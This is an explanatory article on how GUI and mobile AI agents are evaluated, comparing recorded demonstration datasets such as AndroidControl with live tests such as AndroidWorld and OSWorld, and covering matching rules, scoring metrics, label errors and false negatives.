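# Recorded datasets and live-device tests for evaluating GUI and mobile agents

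## What recorded and live tests are

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a phone, computer or website by reading the screen and then tapping, typing or scrolling. GUI stands for graphical user interface, the windows, buttons and menus through which people operate most software. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses each action. Most recent agents are built on a large language model, often one that accepts images as well as text. Researchers test these agents either by comparing their actions with a recorded human demonstration of the same task or by running them on a working device and judging what they achieve.

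### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to book a hotel in New York for Friday night, for under $200 and with free cancellation. The agent receives the home screen and returns a single action, opening a travel app. The phone executes the action, and the app's search page becomes the agent's next input. The agent types the city, picks the date and starts the search. On the results page, it opens the filter panel, sets the price limit, ticks the box for free cancellation and applies both filters. It then opens one of the remaining hotels, books a room and, once the confirmation appears, issues a special action to declare the task finished. The task takes about a dozen steps, and the agent can do some of them in a different order. It can set the price limit before or after ticking the cancellation box, for example, with the same result.

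Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, a test of agents on desktop computers, write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step action on incomplete information. It consists of a set of states S that the device can be in, a set of observations O, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. At step t the device is in state sₜ. The agent sees an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ, and the device moves to a new state:

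sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

The new state produces the next observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent declares success or failure or runs out of steps (15 in the original OSWorld experiments). The reward function then assigns a score, usually 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

The process is "partially observable" because the screen shows only part of the state. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screenshot that shows the foreground application, while the state includes every running process. In the hotel task, the most important part of the state is a reservation record on a company's server, which the agent sees only indirectly, through the confirmation page.

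### What determines the next screen

In a live test, a running device executes the agent's action, and the agent then sees the result. If the agent picks Saturday by mistake, the search page shows Saturday, and the agent has to notice and go back.

A recorded test uses a dataset that holds a reference path, a sequence of screens o* and actions a* that one person produced once, written (o*₁, a*₁), (o*₂, a*₂) and so on. At each step, the evaluator shows the agent screen o*ₜ and compares its proposed action with a*ₜ, under matching rules that differ between datasets. No device executes the proposed action, and the evaluator shows screen o*ₜ₊₁ next whatever the agent proposed.

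Suppose the demonstrator set the price limit before ticking free cancellation, but the agent proposes to tick free cancellation first. On a live phone, the agent ticks the box, then sets the price limit and gets the same list of hotels. In the recorded test, the agent's action doesn't match the demonstrator's, and the next screen shows a price limit the agent never set and the free cancellation box still empty. Showing the stored screen instead of the result of the agent's action can also help the agent. An agent that proposes to open the wrong hotel loses credit for that step, but if the evaluation continues, the next stored screen shows the right page, so the agent never has to recover from the error.

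Names for the two methods vary. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *MobiBench*, call them offline and online benchmarks, while Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GUI Agents with Foundation Models*, divide environments into static and dynamic. But D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, use "static" differently, for live tests in which each task always begins from the same state. OSWorld is static in this sense, even though a running machine executes every click.

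### Screens and actions

An agent can receive the screen as a screenshot, as text, or as both. The text is the UI hierarchy, a structured list of the elements on the screen, similar to the document tree of a web page on Android. In *Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences*, Li, He and colleagues (2020) describe each element by its name (such as "Send"), its type (button, image, checkbox) and the rectangle it occupies. For the free-cancellation filter, the hierarchy would give its label, its type (checkbox), whether it is ticked, and its position.

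The hierarchy is convenient for a language model, but it can be very long and is often incomplete. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, counted about 200 elements on an average screen and kept only those that had a text description or were of an important type, such as switches. Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Android in the Wild*, note that embedded web pages and hand-drawn canvases do not appear in Android's hierarchy, and that developers tend to neglect this information because most users never rely on it. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents*, give similar reasons for the field's move towards screenshots.

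The set of actions on a phone is small. In AndroidControl, a dataset by Li and colleagues, annotators had eight: click, long press, type text, scroll, go to the home screen, go back, open an app, and wait. The researchers added a ninth action, terminate, for their agent, since an agent has to decide for itself when to stop. Android in the Wild instead stores touches as gestures with a start point and an end point, which nearly coincide for a tap and lie apart for a swipe. Desktop agents need more actions. In OSWorld, they output short pieces of Python code that move the mouse, click either button, drag, type or press key combinations. They also have three special actions for waiting, declaring a task infeasible and declaring it done.

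### Where live tests run

The most controlled setting is an emulator, software that runs a phone's operating system on a computer, loaded with open-source apps. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) uses an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13 and resets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 before every task. The apps are fixed versions that need no login and keep their data on the device. The whole environment takes 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space. This setup works well for notes, calendars and text messages but is poorly suited to hotel bookings, because ordinary travel apps get prices and availability from servers the testers don't control.

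An emulator can run commercial apps too. The people who recorded Android in the Wild used emulators, and their tasks included installing and logging in to apps from the Google Play store. An evaluator who tests agents on such apps has to deal with accounts, advertisements and updates, and usually can't see the app's internal data. Wang and colleagues report that most studies control actual devices through Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that passes commands from a computer to the phone. On a physical phone with real accounts, the hotel task could charge somebody's card.

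Web tests span a similar range. Some send agents to live websites, which change without notice and may block automated visitors. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by hosting its own working shop, forum, code repository and store-management system, with data imported from real sites. For desktops, OSWorld runs real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The evaluator can restore a saved snapshot after each task, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder does no damage to the host. Some developers of mobile tests even build stand-ins for commercial apps, which gives them control of the server as well.

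A test is live if the agent's actions change what it sees, so a live test does not need a physical device. *SE-GA* (2026), a paper on training GUI agents, accurately describes AndroidWorld as running on a "live Android emulator". The AndroidControl test is recorded, even though its annotators worked on actual Pixel phones, because the agent being tested sees only stored screens.

### Faithfulness, scalability and reproducibility

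Researchers compare the two methods on faithfulness, scalability and reproducibility. Faithfulness, which Im and colleagues call fidelity, is how closely a test's results match what the agent actually achieves, usually as people judge it. Scalability is how easily a test can be extended to more tasks, apps, agents and runs. Reproducibility means that the same agent gets the same result when someone repeats the test later or elsewhere. Stored screens never change, which removes one source of variation, but most agents choose their actions partly at random and can respond differently to the same screen.

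A test is unfaithful when it gives a false positive, passing an agent that did not do the task, or a false negative, failing an agent that did. Correct verdicts are true positives when the agent succeeded and true negatives when it failed. In the hotel task, a recorded test gives a false negative if it rejects the agent that ticked the filters in the other order. A live test gives a false positive if its checker, the code or model that judges the run, accepts a New York booking without free cancellation because it only checks that the booking exists.

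The table gives invented counts for two tests of one agent on 100 tasks, of which the agent really completed 50.

| | Really completed? | Verdict | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | yes | success | 25 | 40 |
| False negative | yes | failure | 25 | 10 |
| False positive | no | success | 2 | 10 |
| True negative | no | failure | 48 | 40 |
| Reported success rate | | | 27% | 50% |
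| Correct verdicts | | | 73% | 80% |

The reported rate equals the true rate, plus the share of false positives, minus the share of false negatives. Test A is far too strict, and its score is 23 points too low. Test B misjudges one task in five, but its errors cancel, so it reports exactly the right rate. Test B may be good enough for ranking agents by their averages, but it is much worse than its reported rate suggests for finding out which tasks an agent fails or for training an agent on the verdicts.

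Im and colleagues ran one agent on 105 AndroidWorld tasks and had three people judge the full record of each run. AndroidWorld's own checker passed 30.63% of the runs, and the judges passed 32.27%. The paper reports a fidelity of 94.90% for the checker, which is almost exactly the first rate divided by the second, so the figure seems to compare total pass rates rather than verdicts on each task. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, since the three judges agreed with one another 93.01% of the time.

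Recorded tests tend to produce false negatives, which Wang and colleagues attribute to action matching, because it cannot recognise successful routes other than the recorded one. In the AndroidWorld paper, Rawles and colleagues describe live evaluation that rewards the outcome of a task as a gold standard, because it lets the agent take other routes and correct its own mistakes. The accuracy of live evaluation depends on how reliably the checker judges that outcome.

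### A short history

Recorded datasets for GUI agents began with *Rico* (Deka, Huang and colleagues, 2017), which published more than 72,000 screens from over 9,700 Android apps for research on app design, such as searching for similar layouts. In 2020, Li and colleagues reused about 25,000 of those screens to generate training commands for a model that follows written instructions. To evaluate the model, they made PixelHelp, a set of 187 tasks from Google's help pages that annotators had performed on an emulator. The model reproduced the complete demonstrated sequence in 70.59% of the tasks, but the instructions spelled out nearly every tap, which made the problem easier than it sounds.

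Later datasets gave the agent a goal and left it to work out the steps. Mind2Web (2023) covered 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. Android in the Wild, from the same year, was much larger, with 715,142 demonstrations, although 625,542 of them came from only 306 instructions for Google's own apps. AndroidControl (2024) has only 15,283 demonstrations, but they cover 14,548 distinct tasks across 833 apps. Li and colleagues built it mainly to study how an agent improves with more training examples, and they set aside test tasks from apps that were not in the training data.

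For live testing, AndroidEnv (2021) provided an Android emulator that a program could control and on which researchers could define their own tasks. According to Rawles and colleagues, rewarding success in AndroidEnv required changing an app's source code, which suited games better than everyday apps. WebArena (2023) had 812 tasks, of which its best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% and people completed 78.24%. OSWorld and AndroidWorld both appeared in spring 2024. On OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks, the best agent scored 12.24% and people scored 72.36%. AndroidWorld had 116 task templates with randomly generated details, spread over 20 apps, and its best agent scored 30.6%, compared with 80.0% for people. These gaps reflect the agents available at the time. In May 2026, D'Oro and colleagues measured a frontier model at 70.6% on OSWorld.

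According to Zhu, Gao and colleagues in *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (2026), researchers use recorded tests mostly to diagnose single skills, such as finding the right button on a screen, and live tests to see whether an agent finishes whole tasks. The paper describes AndroidWorld and OSWorld as the standard references for live tests.

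## How a recorded dataset scores an agent

### Recording a demonstration

Twenty annotators recorded AndroidControl over a year. They wrote down tasks, such as setting an alarm for 6 am on Saturdays, and carried them out on a Pixel phone connected to a desktop computer. Before every action, the annotator typed a short description of it ("set the hours to 6") and then chose the action on a web page, which sent it to the phone and saved the resulting screenshot. Li and colleagues told annotators to leave out unnecessary actions. Each record contains the task, the screenshots, each screen's UI hierarchy, the actions and their descriptions.

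AndroidControl stores a tap as coordinates, without naming the element the annotator meant. To score taps, Li and colleagues looked up the smallest element in the hierarchy that contained the recorded point. Some taps had no such element, because the annotator had touched an empty area or the hierarchy was incomplete, and the researchers left those steps out of the test. They also made "terminate" the final step of every task.

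### Replaying it to the agent

At step t, the evaluator gives the agent the task, the stored screen o*ₜ and a history of the earlier steps. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, define the history in roughly this way:

hₜ = φ(o*₁, a*₁, …, o*ₜ₋₁, a*ₜ₋₁)

φ reduces the record to what the model can take as input. The history contains the demonstrator's actions, even where the agent proposed something else. Qu and colleagues also tried a version that includes the agent's own outputs where they matched the demonstrator's actions. In Li and colleagues' test, the history almost always shows earlier actions as successful. They point out that on a real phone, an action can fail because the screen is out of sync with the agent or the target can't be found.

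The agent sees the same stored screen next regardless of the action it proposed. No input depends on an earlier prediction, so a computer can score thousands of steps in parallel and in any order.

Some tests also give the agent the annotator's short description of the current step. Researchers call this the low-level setting, as opposed to the high-level setting, where the agent gets only the overall task. The low-level setting is much easier because the agent no longer has to plan. Li and colleagues' best model matched 86.6% of steps with the descriptions and 71.5% without them.

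### When two actions match

A predicted tap rarely lands on exactly the same pixel as the demonstrator's. In AndroidControl, it counts as correct anywhere inside the target element's rectangle, which is also how Android treats a real touch. If p is the predicted point, p* the recorded one and B(p*) the rectangle of the element at p*, the rule is

p ∈ B(p*)

Many datasets don't include these rectangles. For that reason, *OS-ATLAS* (2024), a paper on a model for operating screens, counts a tap as correct within 14% of the screen width W:

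‖p − p*‖ ≤ 0.14 W

Rawles and colleagues used a 14% limit for Android in the Wild in 2023. They also counted two taps as a match if both landed on the same detected element, after enlarging its rectangle to 240% of its size. *GUIOdyssey* (2024), which introduced a dataset of tasks spanning several apps, applies the 14% limit to long presses as well as taps.

The distance rule can be too lenient or too strict. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, the 14% limit is 151 pixels. Li and colleagues print a Settings screen of about this width, on which the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth switches are each 225 pixels tall and the centre of the Bluetooth switch is 226 pixels below the centre of the Wi-Fi switch. A tap 132 pixels above the centre of the Bluetooth switch is within the limit but lands on the Wi-Fi switch. The search bar on the same screen is 953 pixels wide, so if the demonstrator had tapped the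 middle, a tap near the left end would fail the distance rule even though it would work on a real phone. *See, Think, Act* (2025), a paper about on-off switches, uses the rectangle where there is one and distance otherwise, and describes the 14% limit as too permissive for such small targets.

Typed text raises a similar problem. Qu and colleagues require exactly the recorded text in their training experiments. *OS-ATLAS* calculates an F1 score, which measures how far two texts overlap. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, use F1 over whole words when they train agents on recorded steps, and accept anything above 0.5. If P is the share of predicted words that appear in the recorded text, and R the share of recorded words that appear in the prediction, then

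F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the demonstrator typed "hotels in New York". An agent that types "New York hotels" fails an exact comparison but has an F1 of 0.86, so it passes. The wrong query "hotels in New Jersey" also passes, with an F1 of 0.75. For app names, *See, Think, Act* accepts a prediction if either name contains the other, so "Maps" would match "Google Maps".

*OS-ATLAS* requires a scroll to match the recorded direction, while Rawles and colleagues compared only the axis, so scrolling up matches scrolling down. *E-ANT* (2024), which describes a dataset of demonstrations in very small apps, counts any action other than a tap as correct if the agent chose the right type of action, regardless of what text it entered or which way it scrolled.

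Li and colleagues also count a few pairs of different actions as equivalent. The system's "go back" action matches a tap on an on-screen Back button, and "open app" matches a tap on an element with the app's name. These exceptions cover only a small share of the correct routes that differ from the recorded one.

### From steps to whole tasks

Let Kₜ be 1 if the agent's action at step t has the right type and 0 otherwise. Let Mₜ be 1 only if the type and all the details match, such as the position of a tap or the words typed. Over all N steps in the test:

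Type match = (K₁ + K₂ + … + K_N) / N

Exact match = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_N) / N

Exact match, also called step accuracy, can be much lower than type match. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* that Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the right action type on 76.0% of AndroidControl steps but fully matched only 57.3%. They used the rectangle rule for the 57.3% figure and the 14% rule for a separate score on taps.

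For a single task of T steps, there are three common measures:

Partial match = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_T) / T

Progress = (number of steps before the first mismatch) / T

Success = M₁ × M₂ × … × M_T

The task success rate is the average of the last measure over all tasks. Papers don't use "progress" consistently, and some readers may take it to mean partial match. Qu and colleagues report average progress of 19% for GUI-Owl-7B on a sample of tasks, although the model matched 65% of steps across their five datasets. The gap suggests their measure, too, stops counting at an early mistake.

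The following invented task, turning off Bluetooth, uses the Settings screen with the two switches.

| Step | Demonstrated action | Agent's action | Type | Rectangle rule | 14% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the home screen | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Open Settings | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Tap the search bar | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Tap the Bluetooth switch | Tap 132 pixels higher, on the Wi-Fi switch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
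| 5 | Terminate | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Type match is 5/5, or 100%. Under the rectangle rule, step accuracy is 4/5, or 80%, progress is 3/5, or 60%, and success is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. The agent gets credit for step 5 because the stored screen shows Bluetooth switched off. On a live phone, it would have turned off Wi-Fi instead. Under the 14% rule, the agent gets 100% on every measure, including success, even though it would have failed the task on a live phone.

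If an agent matches each step with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes a fraction pᵀ of T-step tasks. At 80% step accuracy, it completes 33% of five-step tasks and about 3.5% of 15-step tasks. Li and colleagues calculate that an agent needs 99% step accuracy to complete 95% of five-step tasks. They extrapolate that their model would need about two million demonstrations to reach that level, even on tasks similar to its training data.

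The measured results roughly fit this formula. One fine-tuned model had a step accuracy of 64–71% on tasks of five and six steps. The formula predicts that it would complete 11–18% of the five-step tasks and 7–13% of the six-step tasks, and it completed 21.3% and 7.6%. The model was particularly bad at knowing when to stop. When the right action was to terminate, it did so only 38.6% of the time and often scrolled instead. An extra scroll fails the whole task, even if the agent has already done everything the user asked.

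### What recording makes affordable

Once someone has demonstrated a task, testing another agent on it requires no phone, no account and no code to check the outcome, so recorded datasets can cover far more apps than live tests usually do. Li and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found that no live environment had more than 20 apps or websites, except one made of simplified web pages.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Apps or websites | Average steps |
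|---|---|---|---|
| Android in the Wild | 715,142 | 357+ | 6.5 |
| HyperTrack | 16,080 | 674 | 5.1 |
| AndroidControl | 15,283 | 833 | 5.5 |
| GUI Odyssey | 8,334 | 212 | 15.3 |

HyperTrack is Qu and colleagues' own dataset, recorded in Chinese apps. Its annotators drew a rectangle around the target of each tap, so evaluators don't have to reconstruct that rectangle from the hierarchy. When the paper appeared, only a preview of the test data was public, and the full set was awaiting a privacy review.

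The figures for GUI Odyssey come from Qu and colleagues and match those in *Learning with Challenges* (2026), a paper on generating training data. *SE-GA* reports 7,735 demonstrations and 201 apps, possibly from a different release, and tests agents on 500 randomly chosen demonstrations. Two scores on "GUI Odyssey" may therefore come from different tasks.

Recorded datasets allow experiments that would be very hard to do on phones. To study how much agents vary from one attempt to the next, Qu and colleagues sampled 512 answers from each of three models for each of 3,438 recorded steps, or about 1.76 million predictions per model. They needed eight machines with eight high-end graphics processors each, but no phones or emulators.

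### Errors in the labels

A wrong label in a recorded dataset causes the same scoring error in every later test. Yang and colleagues found that roughly 20% of AndroidControl's labels had the wrong action type or coordinates. Their corrected test set, AndroidControl-v2, has only 398 samples, so sampling error alone is about plus or minus five percentage points for a score of around 60%. GUI-Libra-8B, their best model in the high-level setting, scored 64.3%, compared with 61.3% for GPT-5 paired with a separate model for locating elements. The difference is 12 samples, too few to rank the two with confidence.

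The errors may also be spread unevenly. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, an agent that always acted correctly would score about 80%. Yet Qu and colleagues measured UI-TARS-72B at 95.1% on the original AndroidControl in the low-level setting. The steps they scored may contain fewer errors, or the model may have learned to reproduce the errors. The short descriptions may also lead an agent to the recorded action even when that action is wrong.

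Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, put the share of flawed samples higher, at about 30%, but they also counted unclear tasks and steps with several correct actions. To find these samples, they ran three agents on the benchmark and picked out the cases all three failed. A language model then proposed corrections, and human experts checked a large random sample of them. Leung and colleagues also replaced exact point matching with the rectangle rule, which Li and colleagues had already used in the original paper. After both changes, Qwen3-VL-235B's score on the harder, high-level tasks rose by about 15 points to 76.5%.

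This gain probably overstates the effect of the bad labels. Qwen3-VL-235B was one of the three agents that Leung and colleagues used to find suspect samples. It had failed every sample they considered correcting, so a new label could raise its score but never lower it. The method also misses any wrong label that at least one of the three agents matched.

### Steps left out and scores that don't compare

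An agent may lack an action that the dataset uses. Some models have no "open app" action and must find the app's icon and tap it. Qu and colleagues follow earlier work in leaving "open app" steps out of their scores on AndroidControl and HyperTrack. In the Bluetooth example, leaving out step 2 would reduce step accuracy from 4/5 to 3/4, even though the agent behaves the same way.

Opening an app is also easier than most steps, since AndroidControl's annotators usually had to name the app in the task. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model recognised 93.3% of these steps as "open app" and then gave the right name 85.6% of the time. It recognised 88.1% of taps and then chose the right target 76.2% of the time. Leaving out these steps is fairer to models that have no "open app" action, but it tends to lower the scores of models that do.

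Qu and colleagues also skip any step where the agent proposes an action that the dataset doesn't support. An agent could benefit from this by giving answers that can't be scored, so they report results only for tasks where at least 95% of steps remain.

These choices, along with prompts and how evaluators convert a model's output into actions, can affect scores more than the differences between agents do. Qu and colleagues measured UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 69.1% on AndroidControl in the high-level setting and 93.0% in the low-level setting. Yang and colleagues measured the same model at 45.2% and 48.5% on their corrected samples. GUI-Owl-7B scored 72.0% in Qu and colleagues' high-level test and 40.4% on AndroidControl in Yu and colleagues' test. Neither comparison isolates the cause, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers often don't release their evaluation code. A recorded score is therefore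 most useful for comparing agents that the same researchers tested with the same code.

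## Why correct runs are marked as failures

When an agent's action doesn't match the recorded one, the agent may have made a mistake or done the task another way. Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability because a recorded dataset can confirm only the demonstrated action. Evaluators still usually count every mismatch as an error.

### Actions that work but don't match

Some correct taps are marked as failures because they land outside the target area recorded in the dataset. *LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a testbed for phone agents, shows a task in which the target area covers only part of a component that responds to touch anywhere. An agent that taps the rest of the component gets the right result but fails the step. In *GPT-4V in Wonderland* (2023), an early trial of GPT-4V on phone screens, the software that marked the regions of each screen sometimes cut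 one target into several pieces, and the model and the annotator picked different pieces.

On AndroidControl, Leung and colleagues' switch to the rectangle rule raised the scores of five models by 6.9 to 11.5 points on its own. A rule about position shouldn't affect the type match, which credits an agent for choosing the right kind of action, such as a tap rather than a scroll. The type match hardly changed for four of the models, but it rose by 15.6 points for Qwen3-VL-235B. Something else in that model's evaluation must have changed too, so its gain of 10.5 points doesn't isolate the effect of the rectangle rule.

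A correct run can also be marked as a failure because the agent types different words from those recorded. In Zhang and colleagues' example, searching the Google Play store for "Excel" brings up the same app as the recorded query, "Microsoft Excel", but an exact comparison rejects the shorter query. The F1 rule with a threshold of 0.5 would accept "Excel", which scores 0.67, but would reject "spreadsheet app", which shares no word with the recorded query, even if the right app came up first.

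An agent is marked down more when a task has more steps that can be done in any order, like the two filters in the hotel task. Zhang and colleagues mention a request to reserve a rental car in Los Angeles on Expedia for 1–7 June, at no more than $60 a day. The task has three filtering actions that work in any of six orders, but the dataset holds only one of those orders. If an agent picks at random among the filters it still has to set, it has a 1/3 chance of matching the demonstrator on the first screen. The next stored screen shows the demonstrator's first filter already set, so the chance rises to 1/2. On the last screen only one filter remains. The agent matches 1.83 of the three steps on average, or 61%, and matches all three only one time in six, although every order it could choose is correct. Sager and colleagues note that people can often fill in the fields of a form in any order.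 A form with five fields has 120 possible orders.

Agents can also reach the same screen by different routes. *CogAgent* (2023), which introduced a model for operating screens, notes that many phones have both a Google app and a Google search bar, and that either works for a search. In *GPT-4V in Wonderland*, the model looked for the Settings app by searching, while the annotator scrolled down to find it. Another screen in that paper had two Google Play logos, and the annotator had tapped one of them. Sometimes the only difference is that one route splits an action into more steps. Leung and colleagues found a cooking-app task in which the recorded action was to type "venison goulash", and an agent that first tapped the search bar got no credit.

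Detours are different because the agent does take a wrong or unnecessary step, then corrects it. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou et al., 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4V noticed that a phone number on a form was in an invalid format and proposed an action to correct it. Such a correction can save the task on a live website, but in a recorded test the agent fails the task at the first mismatch, before it can make the correction. The test correctly marks the step as wrong, but the agent might still have completed the task.

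Even a very good agent will take some detours. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' perception and reasoning errors, observes that the stored answers can depend on information the agent doesn't have, such as the code behind a page or how the task turned out. An annotator who has used an app before knows which menu holds a setting, but an agent seeing the app for the first time may open the most plausible menu, find nothing and go back. The study therefore compares agents' actions with the best choice someone could make from the visible information, and it doesn't count an action as a hallucination if it differs from the recorded one but achieves a valid outcome.

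### How many mismatches are valid

Several developers have reviewed their own models' mismatches by hand. *CogAgent* reports that 42% of a sample of mismatches from Android in the Wild were correct alternatives. *GUICourse* (2024), a paper on training data for GUI agents, reviewed 50 mismatches on web tasks and judged 13 (26%) to be reasonable actions. In another 22 the model had chosen the wrong type of action, and in 15 the wrong position. With only 50 cases, the true share of reasonable actions could plausibly be between about 15% and 40%. Developers may also judge their own models generously.

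Leung and colleagues give a much lower figure for AndroidControl, reporting "multiple valid actions" in 8.12% of samples, compared with 37.63% for wrong labels and 24.13% for unclear tasks. These are probably percentages of the suspect samples that the researchers reviewed, because they add up to about 70%, while the paper estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is flawed. The screening also undercounts alternative valid actions and misses some wrong labels, because nobody reviewed a sample if any of the three agents had matched the demonstrator.

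The share of valid mismatches determines how often an agent's correct actions coincide with the demonstrator's. Let *a* be the agent's step accuracy and *f* the share of its mismatches that were valid. Assuming that the labels are correct, the share of steps on which the agent acted validly is

v = a + f(1 − a)

and the probability that a valid action is also the demonstrated one is

q = a / v

For an agent with a step accuracy of 70%, the *GUICourse* figure of 26% gives v = 78% and q = 0.90. The *CogAgent* figure of 42% gives v = 83% and q = 0.85. An error of 8 to 13 points in step accuracy is a modest problem, but the effect on whole tasks is much larger.

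### How the mismatches compound

Imagine an agent that never makes a wrong move. At each of T steps it picks the demonstrated action with probability q, and otherwise it picks a different action that is just as good. As with step accuracy, the probabilities multiply if its choices at different steps are independent:

P(pass) = q^T

Every failure here is a false negative, since the agent's true success rate is 100%.

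| | 5 steps | 8 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.95 | 77% | 66% | 46% |
| q = 0.9 | 59% | 43% | 21% |
| q = 0.8 | 33% | 17% | 4% |
| q = 0.7 | 17% | 6% | 0.5% |

If each correct step independently has a 90% chance of being marked correct (q = 0.9), an agent that makes no mistakes is still marked as failing more than half of its eight-step tasks. At 15 steps, roughly the average length in GUI Odyssey, it is marked as failing about four out of five.

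The independence assumption simplifies the calculation, but real tasks depart from it in ways that can lower or raise the pass rate. Valid alternatives tend to cluster at particular steps, which lowers it. Suppose that seven of eight steps allow only one sensible action and that q is 0.2 at the remaining one. The average q is still 0.9, but the agent passes 20% of the time instead of 43%. Differences between tasks raise the pass rate. If half of the tasks have a single possible route and the other half have q = 0.8 at every step, the average q is again 0.9, but the agent passes 58% of the eight-step tasks overall.

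An agent's score on a recorded dataset also depends on whether it does things the way the annotators did. A model trained on demonstrations by the same annotators will tend to search where they searched and fill in forms in the order they used, which raises its score without making it any better at the tasks.

### Comparing live runs with recordings

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested how badly action matching can fail by running four agents on 496 tasks in 57 Android apps, mostly on an emulator. People judged from the record of each run whether the agent had completed its task. The agents were weak by current standards, and 121 of nearly 2,000 runs succeeded (69 by AutoDroid, 33 by AppAgent, 10 by CoCo-Agent and 9 by Auto-UI).

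The researchers then compared each run's actions with a recorded demonstration of the same task. Exact sequence matching, which requires the two sequences to be identical, recognised none of the 121 successful runs. Subsequence matching, an idea from the AndroidArena benchmark, requires all the demonstrated actions in order but allows extra actions between them, and it recognised one run. The researchers' own checker, which looks for essential screen contents instead of particular actions, recognised about 79%.

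Both forms of action matching nevertheless had an accuracy of about 94%, because only about 6% of the runs had succeeded. Exact matching marked every run as a failure, so its accuracy of 93.86% was no better than that of a method that failed every run without examining it. Subsequence matching had an accuracy of 93.81%. The percentages for AppAgent imply that subsequence matching passed three runs, only one of which had succeeded. A run can contain every demonstrated action and still fail if, for instance, the agent sets the right filter and later removes it.

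Subsequence matching accepts runs that follow the demonstrated route with a few extra steps, so detours alone don't explain why it rejected nearly all of the 121 successful runs. Each rejected run must have lacked at least one demonstrated action, as the matching rule defined it.

This comparison is much harsher than an ordinary recorded test. An agent working from stored screens returns to the demonstrator's route after every mismatch, so it can still match the next action. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the agents acted on a live device, where an early difference could change every screen that followed. The correct sequence can also depend on the state of the device, as in the task of opening Microsoft Excel, which the agent must first install if it isn't already there.

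The matching rule may also have been unusually strict. Zhang and colleagues say they used the algorithm from Android in the Wild, which originally accepted nearby taps, but they describe it as requiring identical parameters. The demonstrations averaged six or seven steps, so under the q^T formula, exact matching would recognise as few as one of 121 successful runs only if q were about 0.5 or lower, well below the 0.85 to 0.90 implied by the hand reviews. The experiment shows that comparing a live run with a single recorded sequence is close to useless, but not that recorded tests miss every success.

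### The same agents tested both ways

A more direct approach is to give an agent a recorded test and a live test of similar tasks. Sager and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that one agent's success rate rose from 12% to 36% when Zheng and colleagues tested it live, but Zheng and colleagues report somewhat different numbers in their paper.

Zheng and colleagues tested agents on Mind2Web tasks, using both the saved pages and the live websites. In the live test, a person checked that the agent's actions were safe and decided whether it had completed the task. GPT-4V described each action in words. In one version of the agent, the model then chose the matching element from a list, and in another, a human annotator identified it. The table gives results from an earlier edition of the paper, which used 50 tasks, and a later one, which used 90.

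| GPT-4V agent | Tasks | Recorded, every step matches | Recorded, one mismatch allowed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the element | 50 | 8% | 22% | 26% |
| Model chooses the element | 90 | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| Human identifies the element | 50 | 18% | 58% | 50% |
| Human identifies the element | 90 | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

The survey's 12% corresponds to the score with one mismatch allowed, and its 36% is close to the 37.8% in the later edition. Under the usual rule that every step must match, the score rises from 3.3% to 37.8%, or from 3 tasks to 34. This gap is much larger than the survey's, but it varies widely between editions and was 18 points for the same kind of agent in the edition with 50 tasks.

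Live scores are not always higher than recorded ones. FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on Mind2Web demonstrations, scored 24.4% on the 90 recorded tasks with one mismatch allowed, but only 8.9% live. Its training made its correct actions more likely to match the demonstrators', and its mistakes in the recorded test did not change the screens it saw next. Changes to the websites may also have lowered its live score. *WebCanvas* (2024), a benchmark of agents on live websites, found that a model trained on Mind2Web did not generalise well to the live web a year later. Allowing one mismatch is therefore a poor correction for false negatives, because it left GPT-4V's recorded score far below its live score and put FLAN-T5-XL's far above.

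*UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on popular Chinese phone apps. The recorded test had 109 tasks with 545 steps, an average of five per task. For the live test, the researchers kept 86 tasks that agents could complete on the test phones and dropped others because of problems such as failed logins. GPT-4o judged the live runs. The table also shows the success rate that step accuracy alone would predict for five-step tasks.

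| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Predicted task success | Recorded task success | Live task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 28% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 39% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 42% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

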